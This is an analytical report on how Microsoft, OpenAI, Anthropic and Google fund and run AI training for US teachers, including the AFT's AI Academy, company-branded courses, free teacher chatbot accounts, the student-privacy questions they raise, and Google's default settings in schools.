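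Other critics worry about jobs. *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay on the partnership, argues that the companies ultimately want to replace teachers. In public statements on the Academy, the companies describe the opposite aim, and the reported training includes no plan to replace anyone. There is better evidence of a threat to particular kinds of work. Sal Khan, whose organisation makes Khanmigo, compared the tool to putting four or five graduate students in every classroom to help with grading and lesson ideas. The AFT represents classroom aides and university teaching assistants who do some of that work now.

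The chronology also disputes that the union needed the money. In the year to mid-2024 the AFT collected $220 million in dues, ran a surplus of about $3 million and held $60 million in investments. The Academy's budget averages $4.6 million a year, about 2% of those dues. The union could have paid for a smaller academy itself, or for the whole programme if it had cut other spending. Weingarten's claim that nobody else was helping may be true of the government, but it does not show that the AFT had no alternative.

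The union has given up a large donor before. It took more than $7.3 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then ended the partnership after many members said they distrusted the foundation's approach to education.

### What delegates voted on

The AFT does not appear to have held a member vote on the Academy before the launch. Weingarten's letter cited a resolution from the union's July 2024 convention as its guide. Delegates had called for "transparency, accountability, corporate responsibility" in AI (Education Week, 2024) and for the union to engage with technology developers, but did not mention taking the developers' money. The executive council endorsed the Academy on 22 July 2025, two weeks after the announcement and six weeks after the signing with OpenAI.

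The AFT holds conventions every two years, so delegates had their first chance to vote on the Academy in July 2026. They approved AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which commits the union to promoting the Academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative". *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (Sparks, 2026) reports that they also re-elected Weingarten to a tenth term, which is some evidence that she had not lost the support of active members over the partnership. The vote to approve the document is weak evidence that delegates supported the funding, because the commitment to the Academy was one of nearly 30 clauses, most of them critical of the industry.

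The National Education Association's delegates approved a policy statement on AI in July 2024, more than a year before Microsoft's grant. The statement centres on the relationship between students and educators.

### The May 2026 programme

On 27 May 2026, less than a year after the launch, Weingarten presented a ten-point plan for schools at the National Press Club in Washington. Its main demands on technology, set out in AFT's *Where We Stand*, were:

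- no screens, including online tests, from prekindergarten through second grade, except for compelling reasons such as supporting a child with special needs
- no student-facing AI in elementary schools, and supervision by educators when older students use it
- a ban on "social companion" chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until at least age 16
- a safety and privacy standard that companies would have to meet to work in schools
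- research on AI and screens that the industry does not fund
- a tax on large technology companies

Weingarten wrote that she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire". Her plan allows teachers to keep using AI, so it does not contradict the Academy's purpose, but it would keep the funders' chatbots out of elementary classrooms. She based her case for limiting screens partly on an analysis by the neuroscientist Jared Cooney Horvath, who found that test scores had been rising before states expanded classroom technology and often fell afterwards. She acknowledged that correlation is not causation. Much else changed in schools over the same years, so the finding is weak evidence for a ban.

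The plan set no rate for the technology tax. The delegates who adopted the programme in July proposed taxing AI-driven profits, large automation systems and data centres. They also widened the uses of the revenue beyond displaced workers to include public education, pensions, health care and housing.

The union's position on training is less consistent. Sparks reported that the May plan called for federal teacher training developed independently of AI companies. In July, delegates demanded a research consortium free of "corporate influence or industry funding", but for training they promoted the Academy, which depends on industry funding. If company money might distort research on AI, it might also distort what teachers learn about AI. The union has not explained why it objects to industry funding only for research, though it can reasonably answer that no federal training programme exists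 yet.

### The promise on curriculum

Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had so far "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum. Holleran described the courses similarly, but both speak for the union that took the money. Sparks, an outside reporter, also described teachers training other teachers with "limited support from developers". The use of Google's chatbot in San Antonio and the union's campaign against AI in elementary schools suggest the funders do not control what the AFT teaches or says.

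A company can influence a course without writing it. Microsoft's staff led part of the preview in 2025, and the San Antonio workshop appears as a "Microsoft AI skilling event" in a photo caption in Gecker's report. The Academy's page on Share My Lesson offers tools and "learning paths" from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's priority access for course developers makes its products easier to include.

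The companies also give up little by leaving the lessons to teachers, because training in how to use chatbots benefits the firms that sell them, whoever writes it. Weingarten said the companies were slower to agree to the union's safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. Microsoft signed the Standard only in September 2026, after what the AFT (2026) called "months of intense negotiations", and Anthropic signed a binding agreement in November.

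Weingarten's statement is probably true in the narrow sense that the companies did not write or approve the lessons. To judge the companies' wider influence, outsiders would need to see the contracts and course materials, and especially how often the Academy advises teachers to do a task without AI.

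## Courses run by the companies

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic publish outlines of many of the courses they run, so outsiders can see how much of the teaching is about the company's own products. Some courses are mostly about one company's software, while others would be nearly as useful to a teacher who preferred a competitor's chatbot.

Many teachers still have no training in AI. In autumn 2025, 50% of teachers surveyed by the EdWeek Research Center said they had attended at least one session on using it, up from 29% in early 2024 (Langreo, 2026, *Microsoft Joins Other Companies in Trying to Fill AI Training Gap*).

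### Microsoft's programme and credentials

Microsoft launched Elevate for Educators in January 2026. Membership is free and has three levels: Explorer, Expert and Fellow. Microsoft says Explorers get a digital badge and a newsletter, while Experts also get vouchers for Microsoft certifications and chances to attend events. By mid-2026 the community had more than 43,000 members worldwide, according to Microsoft's *In the Age of AI, Focusing More on the Essence of Education*.

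Most of the training is online and self-paced. New members of Microsoft's Elevate programme for educators can qualify through either of two courses, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026). One introduces AI, and the other covers Teams, PowerPoint Recorder, OneNote and Forms, plus a module on cybersecurity. Teachers can therefore apparently join without studying AI, although the programme is meant to spread AI skills.

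Microsoft's more advanced AI course is better balanced because it aims to help teachers identify tasks for which AI is not appropriate.

Microsoft offers a separate credential, which it developed with ISTE+ASCD, Google's training partner. The credential follows an international AI literacy framework led by the OECD and the European Commission. Microsoft promotes its credentials as skills recognition that "can qualify for salary increases or career advancement", though that depends on the teacher's employer.

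### Google's two courses

Google's older course takes two hours and has no live instructor. *Grow with Google launches a new generative AI course for educators* (Breazeal and Gevelber, 2024) introduced it as Generative AI for Educators, a collaboration with MIT RAISE, a university initiative on AI education. Google has since added "with Gemini" to the course's name.

Teachers learn to write prompts, judge the results and use AI responsibly, with Gemini as the example throughout. They can take a final test for a certificate, which some districts accept as professional development credit. Anyone who enrols also gets three free months of Google AI Pro, a paid subscription, according to Google's *AI for Educators*.

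Google promised to offer training to all 6 million US educators, and it is using its newer course, the Google AI Educator Series, to do so. The series opened in May 2026 with sessions of 10 to 15 minutes for schoolteachers. Google designs and delivers it with support from ISTE+ASCD. When the partners announced the project, Google promised "comprehensive Gemini training" in *Our commitment to make AI training available*, while ISTE+ASCD (2026) promised "AI literacy training".

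Teachers can work alone online or attend a session led by a local trainer, who gets slides and a script from Google. The partners prepared trainers at 12 two-day academies between June and September 2026. Seven were for leaders of Google Educator Groups, the company's teacher communities, and only two were for K-12 leaders in general, according to the schedule in ISTE+ASCD's *Google AI Educator Series*.

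Each session ends with a quiz and a badge. Magiera (2026) explained in *Start the year AI-ready with the Google AI Educator Series* that Google held a ten-hour online "Badge-a-thon" in September, where teachers could watch a short talk and a walkthrough, then "complete the quiz together" and win prizes. A badge earned this way is better evidence of attendance than of skill.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

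OpenAI released its first course for schoolteachers, *ChatGPT Foundations for K-12 Educators*, in November 2024. It developed the free online course with the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The course has nine modules and takes about an hour. In December 2025 OpenAI added *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* on the course website Coursera, as part of a new certification programme. Both courses cover some general points about AI, but teachers learn them through ChatGPT.

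Anthropic's main course for schoolteachers is less tied to its product. The company made it with Teach For America, a nonprofit that recruits teachers for schools in poor areas. The lessons follow four steps: deciding what to give an AI system, describing the task, judging the result and taking responsibility for its use. The examples use Claude, "but any AI tool will work", according to Anthropic's *AI Fluency for pK–12 Educators*. The course includes a quiz and a certificate. It builds on a four-hour foundation course that Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency* describes as "vendor-neutral".

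A course that doesn't promote a product can still serve the company's interests. Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, writes in its *Why is Claude for Teachers?* that the quiz made individual teachers responsible for complying with FERPA, the student privacy law. The law applies to districts and other institutions. Teachers need to protect students' data, but they also need to know that they can rarely authorise a company to receive it.

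Anthropic has also produced a kit for trainers, with slides, a guide and a workbook, in what it calls a partnership with the AFT. An instructor at the union's Academy has said that the funders took no part in developing the Academy's courses. The kit raises some doubt about this, but both accounts can be true if the kit is separate from those courses or if the union's educators wrote it.

### The Teach For All partnership

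In January 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Teach For All, a global network of organisations modelled on Teach For America. The partnership would offer AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators in 63 countries. That number includes all the network's teachers and alumni who may take part, some of whom may no longer teach.

Participation was much lower at the time of the announcement. Just over 530 educators had attended the first live training series, about 0.5% of the network. More than 1,000 belonged to an online discussion group, Claude Connect. Over 200 had applied within four days to Claude Lab, whose members get a paid version of Claude and monthly meetings with Anthropic staff. All these figures come from Anthropic and may have grown since.

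The length of the live series is unclear. Anthropic describes six episodes, but Teach For All advertised three one-hour sessions on three dates, each offered at two times. If Anthropic counted the repeats, the full series took a teacher three hours. Neither organisation mentioned a certificate.

The sessions cover AI in general and what Claude can do. Anthropic's examples of the results include a teacher in Liberia who built an interactive climate curriculum and one in Bangladesh who made a maths game for pupils struggling with basic numeracy. These projects involve much more than learning to operate the software, but Anthropic chose the examples and gave no evidence of their effect on pupils.

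Teachers also give Anthropic feedback on Claude. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs the company's work on beneficial uses of AI, told Axios that the teachers were "co-architects" of Claude. Teach For All recommended Claude to its members as "a trusted AI solution". Teachers may give that recommendation more weight than an advertisement because it comes from a nonprofit they already know.

### How much of a course is about the sponsor's product

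Google publishes the most detailed plan, a minute-by-minute outline for trainers in its AI Educator Series. A 15-minute session has five parts:

1. The trainer names a "bottleneck" in teachers' work, such as a lack of time to adapt texts to different reading levels (2 minutes).
2. The trainer introduces a Google feature that addresses it (2 minutes).
3. The trainer demonstrates the feature and corrects its output (2 minutes).
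4. Teachers try it on a topic from their own curriculum (5 minutes).
5. Teachers take the quiz and collect their badge (4 minutes).

By this count, the tool takes up 9 of the 15 minutes (60%), and 82% of the 11 minutes before the quiz. But only 3 of the 14 K-12 sessions that Google lists have a product in their title. The others have titles such as "Evaluate resources and claims" and "Draft parent communications".

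| Course | Share about the sponsor's products | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Explorer (General) | 4 of 5 modules | Microsoft's *Elevate Educator* |
| Microsoft Explorer (AI) | None of 2 modules | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Expert (AI) | 3 of 7 modules | Microsoft |
| Google AI Educator Series (K-12) | About 9 minutes of each 15 | Google |
| Anthropic's course for schoolteachers | No lesson has Claude in its title, but the examples use it | Anthropic |

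These shares are rough because five minutes spent improving a worksheet with Gemini can also teach a skill that works in Copilot or ChatGPT. A module on prompts in general may also use the sponsor's chatbot for every exercise.

Google's advice to trainers mixes good teaching with salesmanship. It wants them to admit what they do not know, follow local rules and remind teachers in every session never to enter information that identifies students. It also wants them to present Gemini as a tool for the "heavy lifting" and to meet "pushback or hostile behaviors" with questions that uncover the underlying concern. The plan sets aside no time for asking whether the bottleneck needs AI at all, although a teacher might save as much time by sharing worksheets with a colleague.

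### The Manhattan workshop

At the July 2025 preview of the AFT's Academy, Microsoft staff had about 200 New York teachers practise everyday writing tasks with Khanmigo and then Copilot.

Peter Bass, a first-grade teacher who was new to AI, asked a chatbot for "an effective letter to parents on attendance". He read the polite, firm result aloud and the room laughed. Bass normally tailored his letters to each student, but he told Singer the tool could be useful if he could find "a way of microwaving it a little".

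Bass had learned something practical and gone from never using such a tool to considering it for his regular work. That outcome would suit a company seeking new users, but also a trainer with nothing to sell. The choice of tools is better evidence of a commercial interest. Microsoft owned Copilot and had supported Khanmigo, so the teachers had little basis for comparing its products with those of its main competitors.

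The union's wider programme that summer covered Copilot, Khanmigo and MagicSchool, a tool from another company. UFT said it did not endorse any of them. It also planned to train coaches to pass the lessons on in more than 200 schools. Through these coaches, examples from one afternoon can reach many teachers who never meet anyone from Microsoft.

### The comparison with drug companies

Singer's comparison of the workshop with drug-company seminars depends on the kind of influence that the pharmacologist Adriane Fugh-Berman studies. Many studies have examined whether such events and gifts change what doctors prescribe, and three of them illustrate what this research can establish.

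In *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns* (1992), Orlowski and Wateska tracked the use of two hospital drugs before and after doctors attended all-expenses-paid company symposia at holiday resorts. Average use rose from 81 units to 272 for one drug and from 34 to 87 for the other. National use at large hospitals did not follow the same pattern. Most of the doctors who attended had believed the trip would not affect their prescribing.

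The timing suggests that the symposia had an effect, but the study covers only two drugs and a small group of doctors. It also cannot separate the effect of the lectures from that of the free holiday, which is a much stronger inducement than an afternoon in a union hall.

Cheaper gifts are also associated with higher prescribing. *Pharmaceutical Industry-Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) linked federal records of company payments to the prescriptions of 279,669 doctors. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug had higher odds of prescribing it instead of its alternatives, from 18% higher for a cholesterol drug to 118% higher for an antidepressant.

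That study is large, but it compares different doctors, so it does not show that lunch changed anyone's mind. Sales representatives may prefer to visit doctors who already like their drug, and those doctors may be more willing to attend.

*Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) came closer to measuring a causal effect. It compared prescribing by 2,126 doctors at 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits by drug salespeople with prescribing by 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the rules changed. The promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% beforehand. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, or roughly 9% of that share.

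The researchers followed the same doctors over time, so a long-standing preference for a drug cannot easily explain the result. But the hospitals chose to adopt the rules and may have made other changes at the same time, and the fall was statistically significant at only nine of the 19 hospitals. This study is probably the best of the three for judging the size of the effect. It suggests that sales contact changes a modest number of decisions, which can still be worth a great deal to a company in a large market.

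None of these studies shows that teachers respond to sponsorship as doctors do. But given their findings, it is hard to accept teachers' or doctors' confidence that sponsorship doesn't influence them as evidence that it is harmless.

### Where the comparison fails

Teachers who like Copilot usually can't buy it for their school, whereas a doctor who likes a drug can prescribe it the same day. Districts sign the contracts, in Miami-Dade's case after months of testing. Influencing teachers could therefore affect purchases only indirectly, through requests, pilot projects or complaints about losing a familiar tool.

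Free accounts for individual teachers weaken this defence, because teachers can start using a product without their district buying it, though the district may still control what they are allowed to use. Anthropic invites teachers to sign up for its teacher version of Claude themselves, and has suggested that they upload class rosters and attendance data. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) reports that Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's schools, criticised the company for leaving out district officials and objected to "bottom-up, ground-up marketing". Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, replied that teachers should always follow district policy and that the company was working on a version for districts.

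Software also requires more instruction than a pill. If a district has already bought Copilot, it makes sense for Microsoft to train the staff to use it, much as a manufacturer trains hospital staff to use a new scanner. The objection is stronger when a company gives the same lesson to teachers whose districts have not chosen a product and calls it AI literacy.

In the US, drug companies' dealings with doctors are more tightly regulated than technology companies' dealings with teachers. Drug companies must report meals and other payments to doctors in a public federal database, which made DeJong and colleagues' study possible. Accredited medical courses must also keep commercial sponsors from controlling their content. There is no equivalent national database for schoolteachers, and Google can design a course about its own product that leads to a badge aligned with a professional organisation's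 standards.

### What the companies answer

The companies mostly argue that teachers need the training and that the companies have a duty to provide it. Justin Spelhaug, the president of Microsoft Elevate, told Langreo that AI providers, including Microsoft's competitors, had "a responsibility" to make AI literacy a universal basic skill. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Gecker that teachers should keep a "healthy dose of skepticism" about technology companies. He has also acknowledged a risk to critical thinking and called for more rigorous research.

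Google says it aims to give teachers confidence with AI so that they can guide students to use it safely. Bent said that Anthropic's education team "doesn't have revenue goals". That may be true, but a company can gain from loyal users even if the people who teach them have no sales target.

Riley's criticism partly supports Bent. Riley thinks technology companies generally want to gain users first and make money from them later, but he saw no obvious business reason for Anthropic, which had done well selling to companies, to enter a field with so little money.

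The criticism that these courses are marketing applies to some much more than others. Free subscriptions for enrolling and lessons built around product features are common ways to win customers, though they may also achieve other things. Anthropic's general course and Microsoft's introductory AI modules look more like education, although they also introduce teachers to the sponsor. In both cases, a company can teach something useful in order to sell its products, so its motives alone do not determine whether the criticism is fair.

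### Studies of the training itself

No public controlled study appears to have tested whether company-sponsored AI training changes which products teachers use or recommend. Google surveyed people who took its two-hour course in 2024 and reported that 42% felt confident about using AI in class beforehand and that a larger share did afterwards. Without a comparison group, the survey cannot show how much of the increase came from the course, and people who feel more confident do not necessarily have better judgement.

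Anthropic says it plans to study how its teacher version of Claude affects teachers' wellbeing and practice in Detroit's public schools. That study will evaluate the tool rather than the training. To test whether the courses serve as marketing, researchers would need to assign some teachers to a sponsor's course and others to a neutral one, then compare which tools they were using several months later. The companies already have much of the necessary data in their login records.

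## Free accounts for teachers and students

A teacher who finishes one of these courses can usually keep using the company's chatbot without paying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all give school staff some form of free access to AI. OpenAI's and Anthropic's offers run until summer 2028, and neither has set a price for after that.

### What the companies offer

OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025. Anyone who works for an accredited US school or district qualifies, including administrators and support staff. Applicants give a school email address, and an outside company, SheerID, confirms that they work in education. They then set up a workspace or join one that colleagues have created. OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025) promised unlimited messages with the model GPT-5.1 Auto, file uploads, image generation and links to Google Drive and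 Microsoft 365. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teachers*, still lists GPT-5.1 Auto, though the page may be out of date.

In an interview with Education Week (2025), Benjamin Riley of Cognitive Resonance called the product "a big digital nothingburger" because teachers were getting ordinary ChatGPT with a promise of better data security.

Anthropic's Claude for Teachers, released in July 2026, has more features designed for teaching. It connects Claude to a map of all 50 states' academic standards from Learning Commons, an education project of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The map breaks each standard into smaller skills and shows the order in which students usually learn them. Dylan Kane, a maths teacher in Colorado who had not yet tried the product, told Langreo that chatbots were already fairly good at this kind of planning when teachers prompted them well. Learning Commons' president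 replied that without the map a chatbot has to guess how skills connect. Teachers also get Anthropic's agents, which can repeat a task on a schedule. For example, an agent can review the day's exit tickets (short end-of-lesson checks) at 4pm and adjust the next day's plan.

To qualify, a teacher uploads a document, such as a school ID or pay stub, to a company called Goodstack. The check usually takes less than a day but can take three. Teachers can use Claude while they wait, but Anthropic's school terms do not apply until they pass, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*. They must also repeat the check periodically. Some people who train teachers fail because no school employs them. Reimers directs professional development for TCEA, a Texas education technology association, but was rejected, as she describes in *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I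 Have Questions*.

Google gives access to whole schools instead of individual teachers. In April 2025 it began including Gemini and NotebookLM, a research and note-taking tool, in its existing education contracts, according to EMARKETER's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic bet on classrooms for future AI sales*. Schools pay extra for more advanced features, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini goes to school*. Microsoft's January 2026 offer gave premium software to educators and college students. Its school licences now also come under the Standard, which restricts the use of their data for training AI, according to Sparks's *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026).

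Schoolchildren get much less from these offers than teachers do. Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude, and OpenAI's teacher edition has no student accounts, though the company says it may add them later. Of the offers below, only Gemini's school edition clearly gives free accounts to pupils under 18.

| Offer and start | Who qualifies | Free until | Main limits | Data terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
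| ChatGPT for Teachers, November 2025 | US K-12 staff | June 2028 | No students; one district per workspace | No training on chats by default | OpenAI |
| Claude for Teachers, July 2026 | US K-12 staff aged 18 and over | 30 July 2028 | No students; five-hour and weekly usage caps | No training on chats; identifiable student data needs school or district authorisation | Anthropic |
| Gemini for schools, April 2025 | Schools with Google's education software, including pupils under 18 | No end date announced | Advanced features cost extra | No training on chats | EMARKETER; THE Journal for data terms |
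| Microsoft premium software, January 2026 | Educators and college students | Not reported | No school pupils | For school licences, no training on student or staff data except some safety data | Axios; Sparks for data terms |
| Google student subscription, August 2025 | College students aged 18 and over | 12 months after sign-up | No school pupils | Not reported | Cai |

### The bill after 2028

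OpenAI and Anthropic have both already extended their free access. OpenAI first promised it through June 2027, then added a year. Anthropic first offered a free year to anyone who signed up by 30 June 2027 and now gives everyone free access until 30 July 2028. A teacher who joined Anthropic's offer in launch week gets about two years instead of one, while a teacher who joins at the original deadline gains only a month.

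Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, told Langreo that he hoped the product would stay free. OpenAI says it may start charging for its product but wants to keep it affordable. It says it will give advance notice, but not how far in advance. Districts usually set their budgets in the spring for a year that begins in July, so a price announced in May 2028 would come too late for many of them.

Neither company has published a future price for its teacher edition, so the prices used here are hypothetical. A district with 1,000 teachers would pay $60,000 a year at $5 per teacher per month, and $240,000 a year at $20. The higher price comes to $240 a year for each teacher, or 44% of the roughly $550 per teacher that the main federal training grant provides for all subjects.

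A district could also have many more accounts than teachers, because other staff qualify. Township High School District 211 in Illinois trained everyone from librarians to switchboard operators, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). If a district had one other user for every teacher, its bill would double. But it could stop paying for people who rarely log in, and it might get a discount. Before Anthropic had a free version for districts, it referred them to its nonprofit discount.

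The district would have to compare this bill with its switching costs, meaning the money, time and retraining needed to change suppliers. Suppose retraining takes three hours per teacher, the length of the AFT's San Antonio workshop, and the district pays $40 an hour. Retraining 1,000 teachers would then cost $120,000. If the district already has Gemini at no extra charge, it would recover that money in six months by dropping a chatbot that costs $20 a month per teacher. If the chatbot costs $5 a month, recovering the money would take two years, and many districts would probably keep paying for the chatbot. A supplier that wants to keep its schools therefore has a good reason to start with a low price.

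Some of what teachers have built may be hard to move, because shared custom chatbots, scheduled tasks and a chatbot's stored memory of a teacher's preferences all depend on the product. Even moving between two versions of Claude can be difficult. When a district takes over its teachers' individual accounts, they have 30 days to transfer what they can, and Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district* warns that "Not everything can move." If a teacher does nothing, Anthropic closes the account and deletes the data. Moving to another company's product is unlikely to be easier.

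Still, schools can probably switch chatbots more easily than they can leave Google Classroom. Teachers can save lesson plans as ordinary documents and reuse their prompts elsewhere, and Anthropic has published its lesson-planning instructions for other developers to use. Riley complained that Claude for Teachers looked no different from OpenAI's and Google's products, but that similarity would make switching easier. The main limit on what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge may be Google, their largest competitor, which includes a similar tool in software that many schools already have.

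### Signing up without the district

Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told Langreo that under FERPA, a district can authorise a company to receive student records but a teacher very rarely can. A teacher who signs up individually accepts the terms without going through the district. Goodstack or SheerID checks only that the teacher works in a school, not that the school has approved the product. Anthropic calls the person who creates the account the "Controller" of the data in it, so the contract makes teachers responsible for student records they usually have no legal authority to share. The district may not know that the account exists, and the individual version of Claude for Teachers gives it no tools to manage the account.

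Anthropic's launch publicity made the problem worse by including examples of teachers uploading student data. In Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026), Bent said a teacher could give Claude a student's past assessments and assignments and have it write an individual lesson plan overnight. Critics objected within days. On 21 July, a week after the launch, Anthropic added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data.

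On 28 August, Anthropic went further by stating that using identifiable student information "requires authorization from the school or district", and it rewrote its examples to use data without students' identities. Teachers who had followed the original examples in the previous six weeks could have shared records without permission, even if Anthropic kept the records secure and never trained a model on them.

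Removing names does not always protect students' privacy. Sparks gives a hypothetical example in which a teacher shares a student's essay that describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. If another teacher asks for help with a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip to Maine, an AI system with access to both could connect the dyslexia to the family. Reimers recommends fictional names, blank templates or invented data for teachers who want to experiment before their district approves the tool. She also reports that some district technology leaders have discussed blocking Claude until they can review it.

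OpenAI's teacher edition has the same gap. The company promotes it as a place to work with student data and also lets individuals sign up. OpenAI has offered districts in 16 states a privacy agreement that saves them from negotiating their own contracts, but each district still has to adopt it. By August 2026 the company was working with more than 100 school organisations, which employ over 300,000 people, but the country has more than 13,000 districts.

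Both companies also let a district take control of accounts that use its email addresses. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026) introduced a free version in which the district accepts the terms once and decides which features staff can use. This closes most of the gap, but it also reduces teachers' privacy because the district can choose to read any member's chats and files. Small districts may also struggle with the setup, which requires changes to their internet domain and sign-in system.

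Sparks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* that Anthropic agreed in November to give districts further contract protections for privacy and safety. But these protections cannot help teachers whose districts have not signed such a contract.

When teachers adopt a chatbot before their district considers it, that order matters commercially as well as legally. If several hundred teachers already rely on the product, the district has to choose between approving it and taking it away from them, which is harder than deciding whether to buy something nobody uses.

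### The "pipeline of future users"

The strongest evidence that a company wanted to be in schools for commercial reasons concerns Google, and most of it predates AI chatbots. In January 2026 NBC News reported on internal Google documents from a federal lawsuit in California, in which families, school districts and state attorneys general accuse Google and several social media companies of marketing addictive products to children. Starry Hope's *Google Sees Chromebooks in Schools as a 'Pipeline of Future Users'* reports that one slide described the company's presence in schools as building a "pipeline of future users" through Chromebooks, its education software and YouTube. Starry Hope recommends Chromebooks and discloses a financial interest in their sale, so it has little obvious reason to exaggerate the case against Google.

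Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech’s “Top Priority”* (2026), an advocacy group's list of court exhibits, quotes a November 2020 presentation called "Business Case for Kids and Families at Google". The presentation's creators argued that bringing children into Google's products "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime".

Other exhibits are about whether YouTube was suitable for schools. In slides from December 2018, Google staff wrote that YouTube "isn't safe, often blocked in schools", and that attempts to fix this had "yet to work". Teachers still wanted to show videos, and Google later built a player that let them embed YouTube in lessons. Kathryn Kurtz, who leads YouTube's work on youth and learning, said in a March 2025 deposition that the company had not measured whether YouTube improved students' learning.

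Google's spokesperson, Jack Malon, told NBC that the documents "mischaracterize our work". He said Google does not market YouTube directly to schools and that administrators have full control over its use. Schools also need parents' consent before giving pupils under 18 access. Justin Reich of MIT explained YouTube's problems more sympathetically, telling NBC that it was "caught between tailoring its product to schools and appealing to a vast global audience" (Daniel, 2026, *Google’s work in schools aims to create a ‘pipeline of future users,’*).

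Malon's points about YouTube may all be correct, but they do not rebut the claim that Google expected schools to supply it with loyal customers. The documents are also limited evidence, because they are heavily redacted and employees writing a business case for a children's product will naturally emphasise its value to the business. They show that people inside Google made the commercial argument, but not that it outweighed every other reason for working with schools. The slides date from 2018 and 2020, so they are not evidence of why Google gave schools Gemini in 2025.

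There is less direct evidence about the AI companies. EMARKETER, a market research firm, citing the Financial Times, says they are betting that today's students will become paying customers. This strategy fits Google better than Anthropic, which does not allow school pupils to use Claude. Anthropic would have to gain customers through teachers and districts, or through pupils who remember the name when they are older.

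EMARKETER adds that classroom prompts help companies refine their models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for teachers contradict this, at least for training on chats. But a company can learn from usage without training a model on it. Using a method it described as privacy-preserving, OpenAI analysed educators' messages from January to mid-July 2026 and counted about 900,000 on report cards and progress reports and 800,000 on lesson planning. Such counts can help a company decide which features teachers might eventually pay for.

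Early loyalty can also fade, at least among schools, which have changed suppliers when something cheaper came along. Apple dominated American classrooms in the 1990s, but cheaper Windows computers displaced it in the 2000s, and Chromebooks later displaced those. Starry Hope argues that many pupils stayed with the systems they had used at school, but it gives no figures.

### The case for free access

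The simplest argument for free accounts is that many teachers already use AI. OpenAI says three in five use an AI tool. If a district does nothing, many of those teachers will work in ordinary consumer accounts, where neither the district nor a school privacy agreement protects what they enter. The teacher editions offer better protection. Anthropic promises not to sell student data or use it for advertising, to encrypt what it stores, and to let districts audit its controls once a year. A teacher who uses Claude to write a quiz without entering student data gets these terms and avoids the FERPA problem.

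Free access also saves money for teachers who would otherwise pay for a subscription themselves. Free trials let districts see how staff use a tool before deciding whether to buy it. Mark Racine, the former Boston technology leader, criticised Anthropic for bypassing districts but welcomed the competition it brought.

OpenAI says that Lynwood Unified, a California district in its first group, treats AI as a question of equity. Free accounts could plausibly help with this, because wealthier districts can buy subscriptions and poorer ones often cannot. But the accounts are not reserved for poorer districts. OpenAI's 2026 partners include Baltimore's public schools, as well as New Trier, a high school district in Chicago's wealthy northern suburbs, and Rye Country Day, a private school in New York. An account is also more useful to a school whose staff have time to learn how to use it.

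Equal access also depends on the accounts staying free. If OpenAI and Anthropic begin charging in 2028, the poorest districts will probably be the first to give up their accounts, after their teachers have spent up to two and a half years building lessons around the tools.

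## Default settings and Google's link between search and AI

Companies that offer free accounts have to wait for teachers or districts to sign up. Google can often skip that step because most American schools already use its software, and it can add a new feature by changing a setting. In August 2026 it turned on Gemini by default for many pupils. Three months later it reversed that default, but told schools they could not have its search engine without AI.

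### How Chromebooks spread

Google has concentrated on schools since 2012, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from lawyers who are suing the company. It offered schools the Chromebook, a cheap laptop that works mainly through a web browser, along with free online programs for writing, email and homework. New Mexico's attorney general alleged in a privacy suit that the free tools had brought Google into more than half of the country's schools within a few years, according to CBS News' *Google secretly monitors millions of schoolkids, lawsuit alleges*. Rogelberg's *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (2026) reports that by 2017 Chromebooks made up more than half of the digital devices sent to classrooms.

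Estimates of how widely schools now use Google's products depend on what they count. Chromebooks' 59% share covers only devices shipped in 2025. heise online's *Secret browser monitoring of schoolchildren?* reports that 70% of schools use Chromebooks and Google's cloud services, and parents suing Google say that about 80% of classrooms use Chromebooks. These figures can all be right, since a school that buys a few Chromebooks counts as a user even if most of its devices come from another company.

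Google says 150 million students and teachers worldwide use Classroom, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). Classroom is probably harder for schools to give up than the laptops. A district can replace its laptops gradually as they wear out, but moving to another classroom program means retraining every teacher.

### Why a default matters

A default setting stays in place unless someone in the district changes it. An administrator may need only a minute to do so, but first has to hear about the new feature, find out what it does and decide whether pupils should have it. Small districts may have no staff to spare for this. If one in five of the country's 13,000 districts never reviewed a new setting, Google's default would remain in 2,600 of them.

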